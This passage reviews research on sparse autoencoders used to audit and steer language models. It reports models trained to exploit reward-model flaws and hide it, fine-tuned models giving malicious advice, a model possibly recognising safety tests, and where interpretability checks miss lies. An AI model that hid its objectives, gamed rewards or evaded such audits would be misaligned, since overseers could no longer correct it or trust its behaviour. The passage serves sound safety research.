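All these groups studied downloadable models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most used Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs whose release made it possible for others to find their weaknesses. Anthropic's more favourable result on biology misuse is harder to assess, because outsiders have neither the dataset nor Claude's activations.

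Smith and colleagues also point out that checking a dataset doesn't require an SAE for the model that will be trained on it. Because the fault is in the text, researchers without access to a frontier model could find it with Gemma 2 and its public SAEs, then correct the data before it is used to train a larger model. Checking datasets is one of the few uses of SAEs with a clear practical benefit so far.

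## Use on deployed models: audits, safety tests and steering

Anthropic and OpenAI were applying SAEs to their own commercial models while outside researchers were comparing SAEs with simpler methods on open models. The companies first used SAEs to change what the models wrote, and later to look for dangerous tendencies before releasing them. Researchers have since tried much of the same work on open models.

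### Steering Claude, and its side effects

In May 2024, two days after publishing the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Anthropic put a steered version of the model online for 24 hours, with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that the model recommended spending 10 dollars on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge. The edit was, in Anthropic's words, "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, but it had a broad effect, and the bridge came up in answers to most questions.

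Five months later, Anthropic measured such effects properly in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Esin Durmus and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. They tracked its scores on two knowledge tests, a standard social bias test, and questions about abortion and immigration.

Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's general knowledge. Beyond that range the model's accuracy fell sharply, and the limits were about the same for all 29 latents. The original study made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge at a strength of 10. That figure appears to be on the same scale, which would put it well outside the useful range.

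Even within the range, latents had effects that their descriptions did not predict. The table shows what changed as a latent's strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Latent | Effect on its own subject | Effect on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
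| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers up 3.9% | — |

The anti-abortion latent changed answers about immigration far more than the immigration latent did. Durmus and colleagues point out that they chose latents by the text that activates them, and a latent's effect on the output may not match that text.

Raising a latent for multiple perspectives and balance to 5 cut the overall bias score by about 3 percent and the age bias score by 17 percent, without lowering accuracy on the bias test. But in a small preliminary comparison, prompting was about as effective and well targeted as steering, which agrees with the later tests on Gemma.

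The closest open work appeared a month later. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, Microsoft's study of Phi-3 Mini, dealt with refusal rather than bias but found similar problems. Steering made the model refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its scores on ordinary tasks. Refusals don't explain the lower scores, because the model refused none of the test questions. A model with 3.8 billion parameters was therefore large enough to reveal that steering has side effects, though only Anthropic could measure them in Claude.

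### A hidden objective in the auditing game

In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a secret goal and asked teams to find it. The model was built for the experiment and was never a product.

The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

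Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not find it. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data.

The game shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but not that they were necessary, because a team that can search the training data can find the documents that describe the flaws without them. The SAE also had an unusual advantage, because Anthropic had trained it on those same documents, and in a real audit nobody would know which documents to include.

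### An open copy of the audited model

In December 2025 Anthropic released a model that outsiders could audit. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents, rewarded it for exploiting the flaws and then taught it to resist questioning.

The original model was trained to hide its flaws, but it still revealed information about them in 11.4 percent of attempts when prompted to continue a third-person passage about an assistant's strange behaviour. The open copy almost never did so after its last stage of training.

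Sheshadri and colleagues then tried Goodfire's public SAE, which had been trained on the ordinary Llama model and not on the planted documents. They added up each latent's activity at the token that introduces the assistant's reply and examined the 20 most active latents. One was active both on the planted documents and when the model exploited a flaw, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film for no reason.

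This removes one of the SAE's advantages in the original game, but the researchers already knew the hidden objective when they searched. In the unmodified Llama model, the same latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so someone who read only its usual description would have had little reason to suspect it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game, and they say they don't know whether the latent would have helped a team find the objective.

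Others have tested further methods on the open copy. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, a small independent follow-up, reports latents that distinguish answers in which the model hides its aim from those in which it admits it. The difference appeared only when the analysis excluded the user's messages. Some of these latents also reflected language patterns the model had before it learned to conceal anything.

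*Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead adds a small set of weights trained to make a model report what it has learned. Asked 100 general questions, the open copy reported 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, but never that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model. The SAE had also found signs of this objective without directly revealing it.

For broader tests, Anthropic's *AuditBench* provides 56 models with hidden behaviours, all built on Llama 3.3 70B, and AI agents that investigate them with various tools. An audit can fail even with a useful tool, because the agent may use it too little or fail to turn its findings into the right hypothesis. Anthropic has also run another blind auditing game on three versions of an internal model that it trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data.

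### Persona latents in GPT-4o

OpenAI used an SAE to explain a problem that researchers had found by other means. Jan Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. A version of GPT-4o trained only on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

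To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's pretraining. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning. For each latent $i$, they calculated

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the latent's average activity on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They averaged this increase over nine misaligned versions of the model, took 1,000 latents with large increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each. Finally, they kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of the answers coherent.

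The strongest of these ten latents, the "toxic persona" latent, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. An observation that doesn't rely on the SAE supports this account. When the team rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

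The toxic persona latent also worked as a warning sign. Its activity separated all the misaligned versions from the aligned ones the team examined. It rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the team's misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code.

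Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that produced it. The fine-tuning was also brief, so an SAE trained beforehand still fitted the model. To see how much depended on the prompts, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so a person reading that list might have noticed them without knowing about the problem. The team did not show how well this works for a problem nobody has described.

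Wang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to repair the version of the model trained on insecure code. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5 percent, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Neither repair used the SAE, which had helped to explain the problem and might have given an earlier warning.

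### The same latents in open models

In May 2025, during a fellowship at Anthropic, Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen were doing nearly the same research on two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's results, and in September they published what they had as *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025).

Their SAEs had about 131,000 latents. OpenAI's had 16 times as many and were trained on 200 times as many tokens. The smaller SAEs still contained latents for evil personas, sarcasm and psychological manipulation that became more active in misaligned models. Switching off 10 of these latents in a single layer made misaligned answers considerably less common but did not eliminate them.

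Arditi and Chen also found that, in Llama, the misalignment latents became more active even after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. An increase alone is therefore weak evidence of a problem, which matters if such latents are used as an alarm.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes caused by the subject would cancel out. They used published SAEs for four open models. For each model, they selected 25 to 39 latents whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment. About a fifth of these caused misaligned answers when raised.

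The table gives the highest share of misaligned answers the team got from each model by fine-tuning it on bad medical, legal or security advice, and the highest share they got by steering the original model with one latent. The steering figures exclude settings that made more than 10 percent of the answers incoherent.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
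| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

The strongest Gemma 3 latent closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona latent, including in how it responds to jailbreaks. The largest model was the easiest to steer into misalignment, but the four models come from different families and use different SAEs, so the table can't show whether size was the reason. The percentages aren't comparable to OpenAI's scores because the two teams used different questions and graders.

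As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 latents chosen at random from those whose activity had changed most. These latents produced misaligned answers in at most 0.2 percent of cases on average, compared with 2 to 5 percent for the selected ones, so reading the descriptions had helped with the selection. The size of a latent's increase did not predict how well it worked for steering.

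Vetter's team reproduced a second OpenAI result in open models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some latents become less active in misaligned models, and that raising their activation again can restore good behaviour. When Vetter's team raised a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty in a Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.5 to 1.25 percent.

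To find out where these latents come from, the team then searched a million publicly available web pages for those that activated the latents most strongly. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of these pages mostly made the models incoherent. After fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini had written from the same material, up to 10 percent of the models' answers were misaligned. The text's format or machine-written style must therefore matter as well as its subject.

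None of these open studies repeated OpenAI's test of whether the latents give a warning when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data is bad. Arditi and Chen, like Vetter's team, used datasets made up entirely of bad or entirely of good advice. The test would need only the models and SAEs they already had.

Finding the persona may not require an SAE. Soligo and colleagues found a direction for emergent misalignment without one, and the direction was nearly the same across independently trained misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona before any misaligned model exists and compares it with random controls. Still, Wang and colleagues say the SAE let them progress faster than with simpler methods of studying activations, because it immediately gave them a list of hypotheses to test.

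### SAEs in system cards

A system card is a document describing the tests a company ran on a new model. Anthropic has used SAEs in tests reported in several of its system cards, always alongside other methods.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) examines whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared snapshots from different points in training, looked for latents that had become more active on test prompts, and suppressed them. They did the same with contrastive vectors, which are directions calculated from pairs of examples without an SAE.

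Suppressing some of these directions made the model more likely to comply with harmful instructions. The strongest effects were clearly larger than those of suppressing random latents, but the model still behaved no worse overall than earlier Claude models. One latent and one contrastive vector each increased several kinds of bad behaviour, so the main conclusion does not depend on the SAE alone. In the unaltered model, the latents' activity predicted behaviour only weakly.

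The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a smaller use of SAEs. Claude had explained that a task would undermine safety evaluations, and Anthropic worried that this was a false excuse. Its researchers looked for latents related to concealment or deception and found none active at that point, apart from those the prompt had already activated. They found this somewhat reassuring.

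When DeLeeuw and colleagues caught open models lying in a game, latents labelled as deceptive were rarely active. Inactivity in such latents therefore can't rule out a lie unless someone has first shown that they activate when that particular model lies.

Anthropic used different tools to support other claims in the same card. To check for sabotage, it gave the model 9,000 past requests from Anthropic's own programmers and looked at what the model did. To check for hidden messages in the model's written reasoning, it trained one copy on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, and the two copies solved mathematics problems about equally well. Anthropic also used attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

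Anthropic was still using SAEs to study Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the latents that mattered for particular actions. These included latents for strategic manipulation, guilt over wrongdoing and avoiding suspicion. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes similar checks of that model's internals.

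Anthropic did not present an SAE result as the reason for releasing or holding back a model in any of these cases. It based its overall judgement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trustworthy on the "preponderance of the evidence" from all its alignment tests. The company recommended that examining a model's internals become a standard part of testing before release, but this recommendation was about interpretability in general, not SAEs specifically.

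The companies now differ in how much they expect from SAEs. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI said their study had made them more optimistic about SAEs and proposed building an early-warning system based on them. Google DeepMind has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Anthropic uses SAEs routinely but seldom relies on them alone. SAEs also face competition from newer methods, and Neuronpedia, which hosts many of the public SAEs, now lists several of these methods alongside its SAE tools.

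### What the companies' access made possible

The table sets out what each piece of work required and how far open research has matched it.

| Work | What it required | Closest open work | What the open work lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias steering in Claude 3 Sonnet | The model's weights and an SAE | Refusal steering in Phi-3 Mini | A test of social bias |
| Auditing game | Weights, training data and teams who didn't know the secret | Copy of the model based on Llama 3.3 70B | A blind game |
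| Persona latents in GPT-4o | Weights before and after fine-tuning | Four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters | A test with slightly bad data |
| Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Weights before release and earlier training snapshots | None of the studies above | The model and its snapshots |

None of the first three needed a model of frontier size. The persona latents appeared in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the side effects of steering appeared in a model with fewer than 4 billion. The auditing game may need a fairly capable model, since the model has to connect dozens of habits to one hidden aim. Llama 3.3 70B was capable enough to do this.

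In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers needed earlier snapshots of the model to see which latents had changed during training. They also used one of these snapshots for part of the analysis because the finished model mentioned being tested too often. Companies that release a model's weights usually publish only the finished version. EleutherAI published snapshots from throughout the training of its Pythia models, but those models are small and were never trained as assistants.

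An audit can influence a release only if it happens beforehand, when even an open-weights model is still private. Outside researchers could do this work without building a frontier model themselves if a company gave them early access to the weights and snapshots.
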